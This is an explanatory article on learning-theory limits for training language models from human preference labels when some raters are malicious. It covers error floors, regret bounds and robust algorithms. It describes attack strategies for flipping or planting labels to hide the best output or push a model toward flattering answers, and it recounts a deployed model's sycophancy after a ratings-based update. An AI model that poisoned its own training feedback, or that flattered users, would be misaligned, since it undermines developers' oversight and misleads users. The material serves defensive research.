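# What impossibility results on corrupted feedback imply for training AI with malicious raters

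## How AI is trained on human comparisons and how corruption is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and developers still use it to shape language models' tone, helpfulness and handling of harmful requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a wider stage called post-training, alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a program can check. RLHF is used when no program can check the answer and the only signal is what people prefer.

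The method relies on honest feedback, but a malicious rater can mark the worse answer as better to degrade a model or steer it. Learning theorists call such attacks corruption, and they have proved impossibility results, which show that no algorithm can do better than a certain limit. For instance, a given share of false feedback leaves an error floor, an error that remains however much data the developer collects. How much these proofs matter in practice depends on how the training works and how corruption is measured.

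### From comparisons to a trained model

After pre-training, a language model only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on example conversations to make it answer questions. Then, for each prompt, the developer samples two or more outputs from the model, shows them to a rater and records which one the rater prefers as a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. The preferred output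 may still be bad, since the rater only compares it with the alternatives shown.

The developer next fits a reward model to the labels. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number, a score r for an output given its prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula, also known as the logistic preference model, links scores to labels:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

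Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. If two outputs score equally, the rater is equally likely to pick either. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of being picked, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. At a one-point lead, then, about 27 of every 100 honest labels favour the lower-scoring output, so the developer cannot tell from a single contrary label whether the rater was malicious, careless or honestly disagreed.

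Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice, a training program minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. A flipped label swaps the two outputs in its term of this average. If the reward model already scores the better output three points higher, an honest label contributes a loss of about 0.05 and a flipped one about 3.05. The flipped label's gradient with respect to the score difference is also about twenty times as large, because fitting responds most strongly to the labels that the current scores make least likely.

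In the last step the reward model guides further training of the language model, which the theory calls the policy. The model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an output of the policy π, and π_ref the model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's outputs have drifted from the old one's, and τ sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty the policy tends to find outputs that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference labels, most often with a method known as direct preference optimisation. A false label then acts on the policy with nothing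 in between.

### Where malicious feedback can enter

Paid raters are the most obvious route. Lambert reports that developers commonly buy preference labels from specialised vendors for a dollar or more each, and describes a small contract as about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer writes detailed instructions and expects to discard some of the data for poor quality, especially from the early batches. Buying through a vendor puts another company between the developer and the raters.

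Users are a second source of feedback, since chat services ask them to give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or to choose between two answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift. It reported no attack, but anyone with an account could submit ratings, and an attacker who uses the service also writes the prompts, which a paid rater may not.

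Teams that can't afford their own raters often train on public preference datasets or use someone else's reward model. One altered dataset can therefore affect many models. A borrowed reward model carries over any corruption in its training labels, and it is harder to check than a dataset because the new user has no labels to inspect.

Finally, the rater may be an AI model. Lambert estimates that a language model can compare two outputs against written principles for less than a cent per judgement. He describes human labels as noisy but with little bias, and AI labels as consistent but more biased. An attacker can hardly bribe an AI rater one label at a time, but one who tampers with the model, or with the principles it applies, could push a large share of the labels in the same direction at once.

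### Fixed datasets and online learning

Theorists divide RLHF by when the labels arrive. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines offline RLHF as learning only from a dataset that already exists. In online RLHF, the learner can also collect new labels during training and choose what to ask about. Industrial practice falls between the two. Developers prefer labels on outputs from their current model, so they buy data in rounds and retrain. Lambert counts 14 such stages for Meta's Llama 2.

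The standard model of the online case is the dueling bandit. A bandit problem, after the slot machine, is one in which a learner repeatedly picks among options of unknown value and sees only the result of its pick. In the dueling version it picks two options and learns only which of them won. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, add an attacker. Each of T rounds then runs as follows:

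1. A context arrives, which for a chatbot is a prompt.
2. The learner picks two actions, here two candidate outputs.
3. The environment draws an honest label with the probability that the preference formula gives.
4. The attacker sees the pair and the honest label, and either flips the label or leaves it.
5. The learner receives the label, without knowing whether it is honest, and updates its estimates.

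The model treats prompts as independent and the true reward as a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and output. The feature dimension d is the number of independent directions in which the reward can vary. The last layer of a real reward model has the same form, and Liu and colleagues list its width as 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. But developers usually train the whole network, so the features change during training, whereas the theory assumes they are fixed.

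Online results measure failure by regret, the total reward lost over all rounds against always choosing the best action. In the version of Di and colleagues, both chosen actions count:

Regret(T) = Σ [2r*(best) − r*(a) − r*(b)], summed over the T rounds

Here r* is the true reward, which honest raters' labels reflect, and a and b are the two actions of that round. If the best available output is worth 3 and the learner shows outputs worth 3 and 2, the round adds 1 to the regret. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, whereas if it grows in proportion to T, the average loss stays constant. Regret is used in proofs, but developers can't measure it directly because nobody observes r*.

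*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) uses the suboptimality gap, because learning from a fixed dataset has no rounds to sum over. The gap is the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. It depends heavily on coverage, which is how well the collected data represent the behaviour of the policies being compared. Uniform coverage, the most demanding condition, requires the comparisons to vary in every direction of the feature space. The paper also considers weaker conditions, under which its guarantees against corruption are weaker.

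### Counting what the attacker controls

The corruption budget C is the largest number of labels the attacker can change. The corrupted share ε is the fraction of the data the attacker controls, so C = εN for N comparisons. For example, a 1% share of 100,000 comparisons is a budget of C = 1,000. If the dataset grows to a million comparisons, an attacker who still has 1,000 labels has a share of only 0.1%, while an attacker who still controls one rater in every hundred has a budget of 10,000. Online results mostly use C and offline results mostly use ε, so comparing them requires knowing which of the two stays fixed as the dataset grows.

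Papers also measure C differently. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies numerical rewards and defines C as the sum of the sizes of the changes. As Di and colleagues point out, flipping a preference label is always a change of size 1, so for these labels the sum equals the number of flips.

The local share η is the fraction of the data the attacker controls within one kind of prompt or one slice of the data. Unlike the other two numbers, it describes where the false labels are. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern medicine doses. An attacker who can place all 1,000 false labels there has a local share of 50% but an overall share of 1%.

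Whether the attacker can do that depends on the kind of contamination. Under random contamination, which statisticians call the Huber model, a random share of the data is malicious. The attacker chooses what the malicious items contain but not which honest items survive. If the developer assigns prompts at random and the attacker only labels them, about 20 of the 2,000 medical comparisons are false. If the attacker also writes prompts, all 1,000 malicious items can be about medicines, but they join about 1,980 honest ones and make up about a third of the medical comparisons. Under strong contamination, the attacker inspects the finished dataset and chooses which items to change, so they can overwrite half of the medical comparisons, starting with the most informative. Papers don't always use these names this way. Mandal and colleagues call their model Huber contamination, but their attacker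 inspects the data and then modifies up to εN items at will, which is strong contamination.

Online learning has a parallel distinction, based on when the adversary decides what to corrupt. A strong adversary sees the learner's choice and the honest label before deciding whether to corrupt the label. A weak adversary must decide before seeing the learner's choice. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, calls the two kinds action-dependent and action-independent. A rater who reads two answers and deliberately clicks the worse one has a strong adversary's information about that item, but not about other raters' items.

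Papers define weak adversaries in several ways. In the setting that *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) adopts from earlier work, the attacker may know the learner's policy and the whole history, and assigns a corruption to every available action before the learner acts. This attacker is weak only if the learner acts partly at random, since it could otherwise work out the next action from the policy and history. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), the attacker chooses which rounds to corrupt before the learner acts. With a weak adversary, C usually counts the largest change to any available action in each round, including actions the learner never takes, so the same attack can use up a larger budget than it would under the strong adversary's count, as He and colleagues note.

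### Reading a bound

Results in this field come as bounds. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret or gap stays below a given amount on every problem that meets the stated assumptions. A lower bound shows that for every algorithm, or every algorithm in a stated class, there is at least one problem and attacker for which its regret or gap is at least a given amount. A lower bound doesn't show how often such problems occur in practice.

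O(f) means that a quantity grows no faster than f, and Ω(f) means that it grows at least as fast as f. Both ignore constant factors. Õ(f) means the same as O(f) but also ignores logarithmic factors.

Di and colleagues, for example, prove an upper bound of Õ(d√T/κ + dC/κ) for their algorithm. The first term bounds the loss from learning with noisy but honest labels, and the second bounds the loss added by the attack. κ is the smallest slope of the preference curve, which is low when some outputs are so much better than others that nearly every rater agrees. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, which settles how the difficulty grows with d, T and C within the model. A developer still can't calculate a loss by putting in d = 4,096 and C = 1,000, because the bound leaves out constants and is in units of an unobserved reward.

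An algorithm that withstands a strong adversary also withstands a weaker one with the same budget, so upper bounds carry over to weaker attackers. A lower bound proved with a weak adversary or random contamination also applies to stronger attackers, apart from small allowances for chance. But a lower bound that needs an attacker who sees every choice and every honest label may not hold when the real attacker sees less.

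## Why a known share of malicious feedback leaves an error that more data cannot remove

An attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels can make two different sets of honest preferences produce the same records. No method can then tell from the records which set is real, and more labels from the same raters do not help, because they look the same in both cases. This holds even if the developer knows the corrupted share ε, has unlimited computing power and can collect as many comparisons as it likes.

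### One pair of outputs in two possible worlds

Suppose many raters compare the same two outputs. In world A, honest raters prefer the first output with probability 1/2 + δ. In world B, they prefer it with probability 1/2 − δ, so the second output is better. The developer has to decide from the labels which world is real.

Under strong contamination, the attacker inspects the finished labels and can change up to a share ε of them. In world A, about (1/2 + δ)N of the N labels favour the first output. The attacker picks δN of these at random and flips them, which leaves an even split. In world B, only about (1/2 − δ)N labels favour the first output, and the attacker flips δN labels in the other direction. In both worlds the developer receives what looks like N tosses of a fair coin. The attack needs δN flips, so it works whenever δ is at most ε, apart from a small allowance for chance.

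Under random contamination, the attacker writes a random share ε of the labels and cannot touch the rest. In world A it makes all its labels favour the second output, so the first output's recorded share falls to (1 − ε)(1/2 + δ). This equals 1/2 when

δ = ε / (2(1 − ε))

In world B the attacker favours the first output and reaches the same even split. If the honest lead is smaller, the attacker votes both ways in the proportion that still gives an even split. Random contamination can hide a lead only about half as large as flipping labels can, because a planted label only adds a vote to one side, while a flip also removes one from the other.

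The Bradley–Terry formula turns these probabilities into reward differences. In the table, "hidden lead" is the largest difference in true reward that the attacker can conceal.

| Corrupted share ε | Undecidable range, strong contamination | Hidden lead | Undecidable range, random contamination | Hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49–51% | 0.04 | 49.5–50.5% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 45–55% | 0.20 | 47.4–52.6% | 0.11 |
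| 10% | 40–60% | 0.41 | 44.4–55.6% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 30–70% | 0.85 | 37.5–62.5% | 0.51 |

The number of comparisons does not appear in either condition on δ. With honest labels, the recorded share typically differs from the true share by about 1/(2√N), which is 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons and half a point for 10,000. A developer with honest raters could tell 51% from 49% with about 10,000 comparisons. If strong contamination affected 5% of the labels, even a billion comparisons would not be enough. Past the first few hundred comparisons, most of the uncertainty comes from the attacker, and buying more labels from the same pool does not reduce that part.

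No decision rule can avoid this problem. The labels look the same in both worlds, so any rule picks the first output with the same probability p in both. The rule is wrong with probability p in world B and 1 − p in world A, and one of these is at least 1/2. Tossing a coin is the safest choice. On average it loses half the hidden lead in either world, or 0.10 at a 5% share of strong contamination. To do better, the developer needs information that the attacker has not tampered with, such as trusted data.

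Reinforcement learning can turn a small error in the reward into a large change in behaviour, even though the attacker can only hide which of two nearly equal outputs is better. The usual training objective is average reward minus τ times the drift from the old model. It is maximised exactly by multiplying each output's old probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the output's reward, and rescaling. Suppose honest raters prefer a neutral answer to a flattering one 52.5% of the time, which is a true reward lead of 0.10. An attacker who flips 5% of all labels to favour the flattering answer reduces the recorded share to 47.5%, and the reward model learns a lead of 0.10 for the flattering answer. If both answers started out equally likely and τ is 0.05, the trained model gives the neutral answer 88% of the time with honest labels and 12% of the time with corrupted ones. The loss in true reward is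 still under 0.08, so a developer who cares only about average reward might accept it.

### Online learning with a fixed budget

In online learning, the simplest lower bound on regret, the total loss from choosing worse options, is proportional to the corruption budget C. Suppose an attacker replaces the first C labels with coin tosses. The learner learns nothing in those rounds, so in at least one possible world it chooses badly about half the time and loses a constant amount on each bad choice. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) studies the multi-armed bandit, which has K separate options and numerical rewards. Di and colleagues credit it with the proof that regret must grow linearly in C.

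Gupta, Koren and Talwar also gave an algorithm, BARBAR, whose guarantee comes close to this lower bound. An earlier algorithm had a guarantee of order K^1.5·C·√T, in which the corruption C multiplies the regret from ordinary learning, so even a few corrupted rewards weakened it. BARBAR's guarantee is of order √(KT) + KC, in which the attack only adds to that regret. With K = 10 options and T = one million rounds, an attacker can change about 300 rewards before the regret rises noticeably above its level on a hard honest problem.

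The theory describes a language model's outputs by d features instead of treating them as K unrelated options, and the lower bound then grows with d as well. For linear bandits with numerical rewards, He and colleagues list a lower bound of Ω(d√T + dC) when the learner knows C. They credit the dC part to *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020). Di and colleagues adapt that paper's argument to comparisons and prove a lower bound of Ω((d√T + dC)/κ).

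The hard instance has d outputs, each with its own feature. One output has value 1/4 and the others have value 0. Honest raters prefer the good output to any other with probability 3/4, and they choose at random between any two of the others. The attacker knows which output is good. Whenever that output appears in a comparison, the attacker replaces the label with a coin toss, stopping after C such comparisons. Until then, every label the learner sees is a coin toss, regardless of which output is good.

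Suppose d = 100 and C = 1,000. The learner shows two outputs per round, so after 25,000 rounds it has shown 50,000, and at most 50 of the 100 outputs can have appeared 1,000 times. If the good output is among the other 50, the learner still knows nothing about it and has lost 1/2 in nearly every round, more than 12,000 in total. If the attacker had instead spoiled the first 1,000 rounds, the learner would have lost at most 500 in those rounds. The dimension multiplies the damage because the learner has to test each output about 1,000 times before it can trust the results, while the attacker uses its budget on only one output.

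If the attacker controls a fixed share ε of the T rounds, then C = εT, and dividing the bound by T gives an average loss per round of order (d/√T + dε)/κ. As T grows, the first term vanishes and the second remains as the error floor. If C is fixed instead, both terms vanish. The result requires T to be at least dC, so it covers only shares up to 1/d.

Di and colleagues get the factor 1/κ by stretching all rewards by 1/κ and flattening the preference curve by the same factor. Raters give exactly the same labels as before, but each of the learner's mistakes loses 1/κ times as much reward. Their curve is a straight line over the relevant range, whereas the Bradley–Terry curve bends. The hard instance works for any curve, because coin tosses can mask a logistic preference as well as a linear one, so the dC lower bound also holds for Bradley–Terry labels. It is less clear that the bound for those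 labels must include 1/κ. For the logistic curve, Di and colleagues give a second algorithm that removes κ from the term that grows with √T but keeps it in the corruption term. They explain that a strong adversary can save its flips for comparisons on which nearly all raters agree, but they prove no matching lower bound for that curve. The factor 1/κ grows quickly with B, the largest allowed size of the reward parameters. It is at least about 10 for B = 1 and about 400 for B = 3.

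The multiplication by d also depends on the attacker seeing what the learner picks. A weak adversary's budget counts changes even to actions the learner never takes, so hiding the good output uses some of the budget in every round, and the budget runs out after about C rounds. Results for K options fit this explanation. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that any algorithm can suffer regret of Ω(KC) when the attacker has budget C. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) reduces BARBAR's corruption term from KC to C, but adds a term that does not depend on T. Both results can hold only if they concern different attackers, and He and colleagues note that in BARBAR's setting the attacker commits before the learner chooses.

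The damage also depends on how the corruption is targeted. He et al. point out that a reward that deviates from the linear formula by up to ε in each round counts as corruption with C = εT. When such errors are spread fairly evenly over the rounds, earlier work on a finite set of actions reached a loss of about ε√d per round and proved that this is nearly the best possible. An attacker who targets the corruption can cause a loss of order dε per round.

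### The same multiplication in a fixed dataset

In offline learning, suppose there are d outputs with separate values, and a dataset of N comparisons covers all pairs of them equally. Each output then appears in 2/d of the comparisons. One output is better than the rest, which are tied, and honest raters prefer it with probability 1/2 + δ. To hide this advantage under strong contamination, the attacker flips a share δ of the comparisons in which the better output appears, or 2δ/d of the whole dataset. A corrupted share ε can therefore hide any advantage up to δ = dε/2.

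With 10 outputs and 1% of the labels corrupted, δ is 5%, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.20. Hiding the same lead with a single pair required corrupting 5% of the labels. All ten possible worlds now produce the same 50/50 labels, so in at least one of them the developer picks the good output no more than one time in ten, and the suboptimality gap is at least 0.18. As before, this bound does not depend on N. With 200 outputs, a 1% share covers every comparison that includes the good output, so the attacker can hide a lead of any size.

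The attacker in this example changes only labels and leaves the prompts and outputs alone. The same count works for recorded numerical rewards. Each output supplies N/d of them, so an attacker who can change εN rewards controls a share dε of the rewards for one output and can hide a lead of that order. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that, with numerical rewards, a learner that has to find the best policy cannot avoid an error that grows with the dimension in the worst case. They leave open whether easier tasks, such as estimating the value of a given policy, avoid this error. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the known lower bound for linear problems as order dζ/n, where ζ is the total corruption over n episodes. For a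 fixed corrupted share ε, this is dε times the number of steps in an episode.

Most of the general theorems concern numerical rewards.

| Floor | Setting | Feedback | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order C | K options, online | Numerical rewards | Gupta, Koren and Talwar |
| Ω(KC) | K options, online | Numerical rewards | *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* |
| Ω(dC) | Linear bandits, online | Numerical rewards | Bogunovic and colleagues |
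| Order dε | Linear problems, fixed dataset | Numerical rewards | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ω((d√T + dC)/κ) | Dueling bandits, online | Preference labels | Di and colleagues |

The two-world argument and the example with d outputs apply directly to preference labels, but they cover only a single choice between outputs. They do not give the exact error floor for every dataset, or for tasks in which the model takes many steps before a rater compares the results.

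### How close algorithms come to the floor

For online learning with a known budget, algorithms nearly reach the floor. The upper bound of Di and colleagues matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and He and colleagues attain Õ(d√T + dC) for numerical rewards. Both use uncertainty weighting, which gives less weight to labels about things the learner knows little about. For a comparison with uncertainty u, the weight is

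w = min(1, α/u), with α = √d/(C√κ)

Here u measures the uncertainty that remains about the difference between the two outputs after the earlier comparisons. After n full-weight comparisons in the same direction, u is about 1/√n, if the outputs differ by one unit of features and κ is close to 1. With d = 100 and C = 1,000, α is 0.01, so a label counts in full only after about 10,000 full-weight comparisons in that direction. Uncertain comparisons receive little weight because a false label does the most harm where there is little other evidence to contradict it.

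Without weights, He and colleagues explain, each corrupted reward can move the estimate by a constant amount in the standard analysis. The learner then has to widen its margin of error by C, which adds a term of order C√T to the regret. With weights, a flipped label can move the estimate by at most α, measured in units of the learner's own uncertainty. All C flips together move it by at most αC = √(d/κ), about as much as ordinary noise does, so the margin of error doesn't grow with C. However, the learner learns more slowly from the down-weighted comparisons, and this produces the dC/κ term.

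With realistic values such as d = 10, C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, d√T and dC are each 10,000, ignoring constants and κ. A bound of order dC√T would be ten million. That is uninformative, because the loss per round is at most a small constant, so the total loss is already at most a small multiple of a million.

Ye and colleagues extend the method to fixed datasets with numerical rewards. There, each item's weight depends on all the others, so their algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until they settle. Its error from corruption is of order dζ/n, which matches the lower bound for linear problems. It requires a known corruption level and data that cover the best policy. Their practical version, which uses neural networks, scored 104% higher under data corruption than the best earlier method of its type.

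Mandal and colleagues handle preference labels in a fixed dataset by a different route. They fit the reward model with a trimmed likelihood, which leaves out the comparisons that the model finds hardest to explain:

1. Start with a reward model that scores all outputs equally.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons that the current model makes most probable.
3. Refit the model to those comparisons.
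4. Repeat the selection and the refit until the fit improves by less than ε².

Because the attacker may also alter the features of the compared outputs, the algorithm first rescales the features with an estimate that resists outliers and filters out suspicious items. It then passes the fitted rewards to an existing corruption-robust method, which chooses the policy.

Trimming removes false labels that clearly contradict the rest of the data, but it cannot show which of the two worlds produced the labels. Suppose 100,000 labels on one pair of outputs split evenly and ε is 5%, so the algorithm has to drop 5,000 labels. If it drops 5,000 that favour the second output, 50,000 of the remaining 95,000 favour the first, or 52.6%. If it drops 5,000 that favour the first, 47.4% of the remaining labels favour it. The two fits are equally good but disagree about which output is preferred.

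The remaining error depends on how well the data cover the feature space. Under uniform coverage, Mandal and colleagues prove a gap of order ε^(1−o(1)), where ε is the corrupted share. The exact dependence is ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), slightly worse than proportional, so cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% reduces this part of the bound about sixfold instead of tenfold. The bound also contains 1/ξ, where ξ measures coverage in the worst-covered direction. Data with features of limited length cannot cover many directions well at once, so ξ shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, which makes the bound depend on the dimension d. The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε. For a single-step problem whose features have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 4/d, so at a 1% share the guarantee covers at most 80 dimensions.

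Mandal and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, a low relative condition number. Under it, the data may cover some directions poorly, provided that the target policy's outputs do not vary much more in any direction than the collected ones do. The labels then do not determine a single reward model, so the algorithm keeps a confidence set of all reward models that explain the data nearly as well as the best fit, and chooses a policy that does well under the most pessimistic of them. The allowed gap from the best fit has one part that shrinks as N grows and another, 6εH√d, that doesn't, where H is the number of steps. With ε = 1%, d = 100 and H = 1, the fixed part is 0.6 per comparison. A model that scores every output equally has an average loss of only 0.69, so it would usually stay in the set. This suggests that the guarantee is far from tight at such sizes.

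The resulting gap is of order ε^(1/4), which shrinks slowly as ε falls. If the attacker's share falls from 1% to 0.01%, a bound proportional to ε becomes 100 times smaller, but ε^(1/4) falls only from 0.32 to 0.10. The exponent is this small partly because the algorithm gets only values from the robust method it relies on, and has to estimate from them which way to adjust the rewards. With an added condition on how well the data cover the best policy's average features, Mandal and colleagues can build a method that provides this direction directly, and the gap improves to order √ε.

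None of these papers shows that √ε is the best possible error under partial coverage. Zhang and colleagues have the same gap between √ε and ε for numerical rewards and list closing it as an open problem. Ye and colleagues get an error that grows linearly with the corruption, but their attacker corrupts the data during collection, and they measure the corruption differently. The two-world argument therefore guarantees only a floor of order ε, and some of the extra error in the preference results may come from the algorithms.

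*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to several interacting agents, each with its own preference labels. It measures failure by the Nash gap, the total the agents could gain if each changed its own policy while the others kept theirs. Under uniform coverage, the gap is of order nε^(1−o(1)) for n agents. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it, the gap is of order n√ε. The algorithms for both cases need an impractical amount of computation because finding an equilibrium is hard. For a looser kind of equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate their choices, the paper gives a faster algorithm with the same √ε dependence. These upper bounds show that the error need not scale with a worse power of ε for several agents than for one, but they don't establish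 a new lower bound.

All of these algorithms take C or ε as an input, and the guarantees change when the developer has to guess it.

### What is known about exact constants

The bounds above leave out constant factors. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) determines them exactly for yes-or-no classification, where every input has one right answer and the error is the share of new inputs that the learner gets wrong.

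The smallest error a learner can guarantee depends on whether it may randomise its answers. Suppose an attacker can change any share ε of the dataset, here 5%. A learner that gives one fixed answer per input cannot guarantee an error below 2ε, or 10%. If it may answer at random, with probabilities it chooses, the best guarantee is 1.5ε, or 7.5%. This falls to ε, or 5%, if the learner also knows how honest inputs are distributed, or if the attacker can change only labels. A developer who writes the prompts and sends them to raters can easily find out that distribution.

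The proof that a learner with fixed answers can be forced to an error of 2ε uses the two-world argument. Suppose two possible rules disagree on a share 2ε of inputs. The attacker can corrupt a share ε of the data so that the labels on those inputs follow each rule half the time, which makes the data look the same whichever rule is true. If all the disagreement falls on one input that appears many times, a learner that always gives that input the same answer is wrong on the whole share 2ε in one of the worlds, while a learner that tosses a coin each time is wrong on half of that share in both. Blanc shows that when no single input makes up much of the data, a learner with fixed answers can do nearly as well by tossing the coin once for each input and keeping the result.

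Under random contamination, the lowest error a learner can achieve with randomised answers is ½·ε/(1 − ε), or 2.6% at a 5% malicious share. This is also the limit on δ for a single pair of outputs, because in both problems the attacker can add enough false labels to cancel the honest majority's margin. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can do better, but their method reached this error only with more samples than there are possible inputs. Blanc's method reaches it with a number of samples proportional to the complexity of the set of possible rules.

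These percentages do not apply to preference data in general, because honest raters disagree, a reward model has to generalise across many kinds of comparison, and the loss depends on how much better one output is as well as which is better.

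## What it costs not to know how much feedback is malicious

These algorithms take the corruption budget C as an input, but a developer rarely knows it. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) gives a fast method for a family of feedback models that includes the logistic curve, but its main guarantee still assumes that the learner knows C. Guessing C too low leaves the training open to attack, and guessing it too high reduces performance. In online learning against a strong adversary, no algorithm can avoid this tradeoff.

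### Why a learner that does well on honest data is easy to fool

Take any algorithm, and let R be a limit on its regret that holds on every problem with honest feedback. He and colleagues prove that an attacker with a budget of order R/d can then force expected regret proportional to T on some problem. The smallest possible R is of order d√T, so a learner that is as good as possible on honest data can fail once C reaches the order of √T. The proof extends to any d an argument that Bogunovic and colleagues had made for d = 2. It compares two problems with d options and noise-free numerical rewards:

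1. In the honest problem, option 1 is worth 1/4 and every other option is worth 1/8. Each choice of another option costs 1/8, so a learner with regret of at most R makes at most 8R such choices on average.
2. These choices fall on d − 1 options, so at least one of them, say option 2, gets at most 8R/(d − 1) choices on average. With probability at least 1/2, the learner chooses it fewer than 16R/(d − 1) times.
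3. In the attacked problem, option 2 is worth 3/8, which makes it the best. Whenever the learner tries it, the attacker lowers the reward to 1/8, until it has spent a budget of about 4R/(d − 1).
4. While the budget lasts, the learner sees the same rewards as in the honest problem and makes the same choices. With probability at least 1/2 it never uses up the attacker's budget, and it loses 1/8 in nearly every round.

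A learner keeps its regret low by dropping options that look bad after a few trials, so the attacker only has to spoil those few trials. A learner that knew the attacker's budget could protect itself here. Each false reward uses 1/4 of a unit of that budget, so the attacker can spoil at most 16R/(d − 1) trials. A learner that tried every option slightly more often than that would eventually see the true reward of 3/8. But testing all d − 1 options this often adds about 2R in regret when nobody is attacking, which exceeds the limit R.

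The same argument works for preference labels. Suppose there are ten outputs, and honest raters prefer output 1 to each of the others 75% of the time, which is a reward lead of 1.1. Over a million rounds, a learner with regret of 10,000 (d√T for d = 10, without constants) can show the other nine outputs only about 9,100 times in total. At least one of them, say output 2, appears at most about 1,000 times on average, and fewer than about 2,000 times with probability at least 1/2.

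Now suppose that output 2 is really the best, with a lead of 1.1 over output 1. Honest raters would prefer it to output 1 75% of the time and to the other eight outputs 90% of the time. The attacker flips enough of output 2's wins to lower these rates to 25% and 50%, which makes it look like an ordinary output. This takes at most one flip for every two of its comparisons, so about 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of all labels, are enough to hide the best output. The learner keeps showing output 1 and loses about 2.2 per round, because both of the outputs it shows are 1.1 worse than the best one. With He and colleagues' numerical rewards, the proof's constants give a budget of about 4,400 for the same R and d.

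The attacker has to reach nearly every comparison that includes output 2, but it can ignore the others. The developer gets no warning, because the records look exactly like those of a successful run with honest raters. The developer therefore cannot start with little protection and add more once the records look wrong.

### Choosing a tolerance threshold

He and colleagues deal with an unknown budget by running their uncertainty-weighting algorithm with a tolerance threshold C̄ in place of C. Di and colleagues do the same for comparisons. The weight of a comparison with uncertainty u is still min(1, α/u), but now α = √d/(C̄√κ), so a higher threshold gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. The guarantee for comparisons has two cases:

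- If C is at most C̄, the regret is Õ((d√T + dC̄)/κ).
- If C is greater than C̄, the regret is O(T), which is true of any algorithm because the loss per round is limited.

The result for numerical rewards is the same but without κ. In both results, the penalty depends on C̄ and not on C, so it applies even if every rater is honest.

The loss from not knowing how much feedback is malicious comes from the reduced weights. With κ close to 1, the loss in a round is at most about √d·u. Over all the rounds with reduced weight, u adds up to at most about d/α = √d·C̄, so the total loss in those rounds is at most about dC̄.

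The protection ends because C flips can move the estimate by up to αC, or √d·C/C̄ when κ is 1, while the algorithm allows for an error of order √d. Once C is well above C̄, the true rewards may lie outside the range the algorithm considers, so it may rule out the best output. The theorem stops giving a useful guarantee above C̄, but it doesn't imply that training collapses as soon as C passes that threshold.

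A threshold of √T doesn't change the order of the regret bound, because dC̄ is then no larger than the d√T term that is already there. Beyond that point, each additional false label that the algorithm can withstand adds about d to the bound. The lower bound from He and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve this tradeoff by more than constant and logarithmic factors. An algorithm with threshold C̄ = R/d has regret of order R on honest data, and every algorithm with regret R on honest data can fail when the number of false labels is of order R/d.

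The table shows the bound d√T + dC̄ for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and κ.

| Tolerance threshold C̄ | Share of labels | Regret bound, d = 10 | Regret bound, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 110,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1,010,000 | 10,100,000 |

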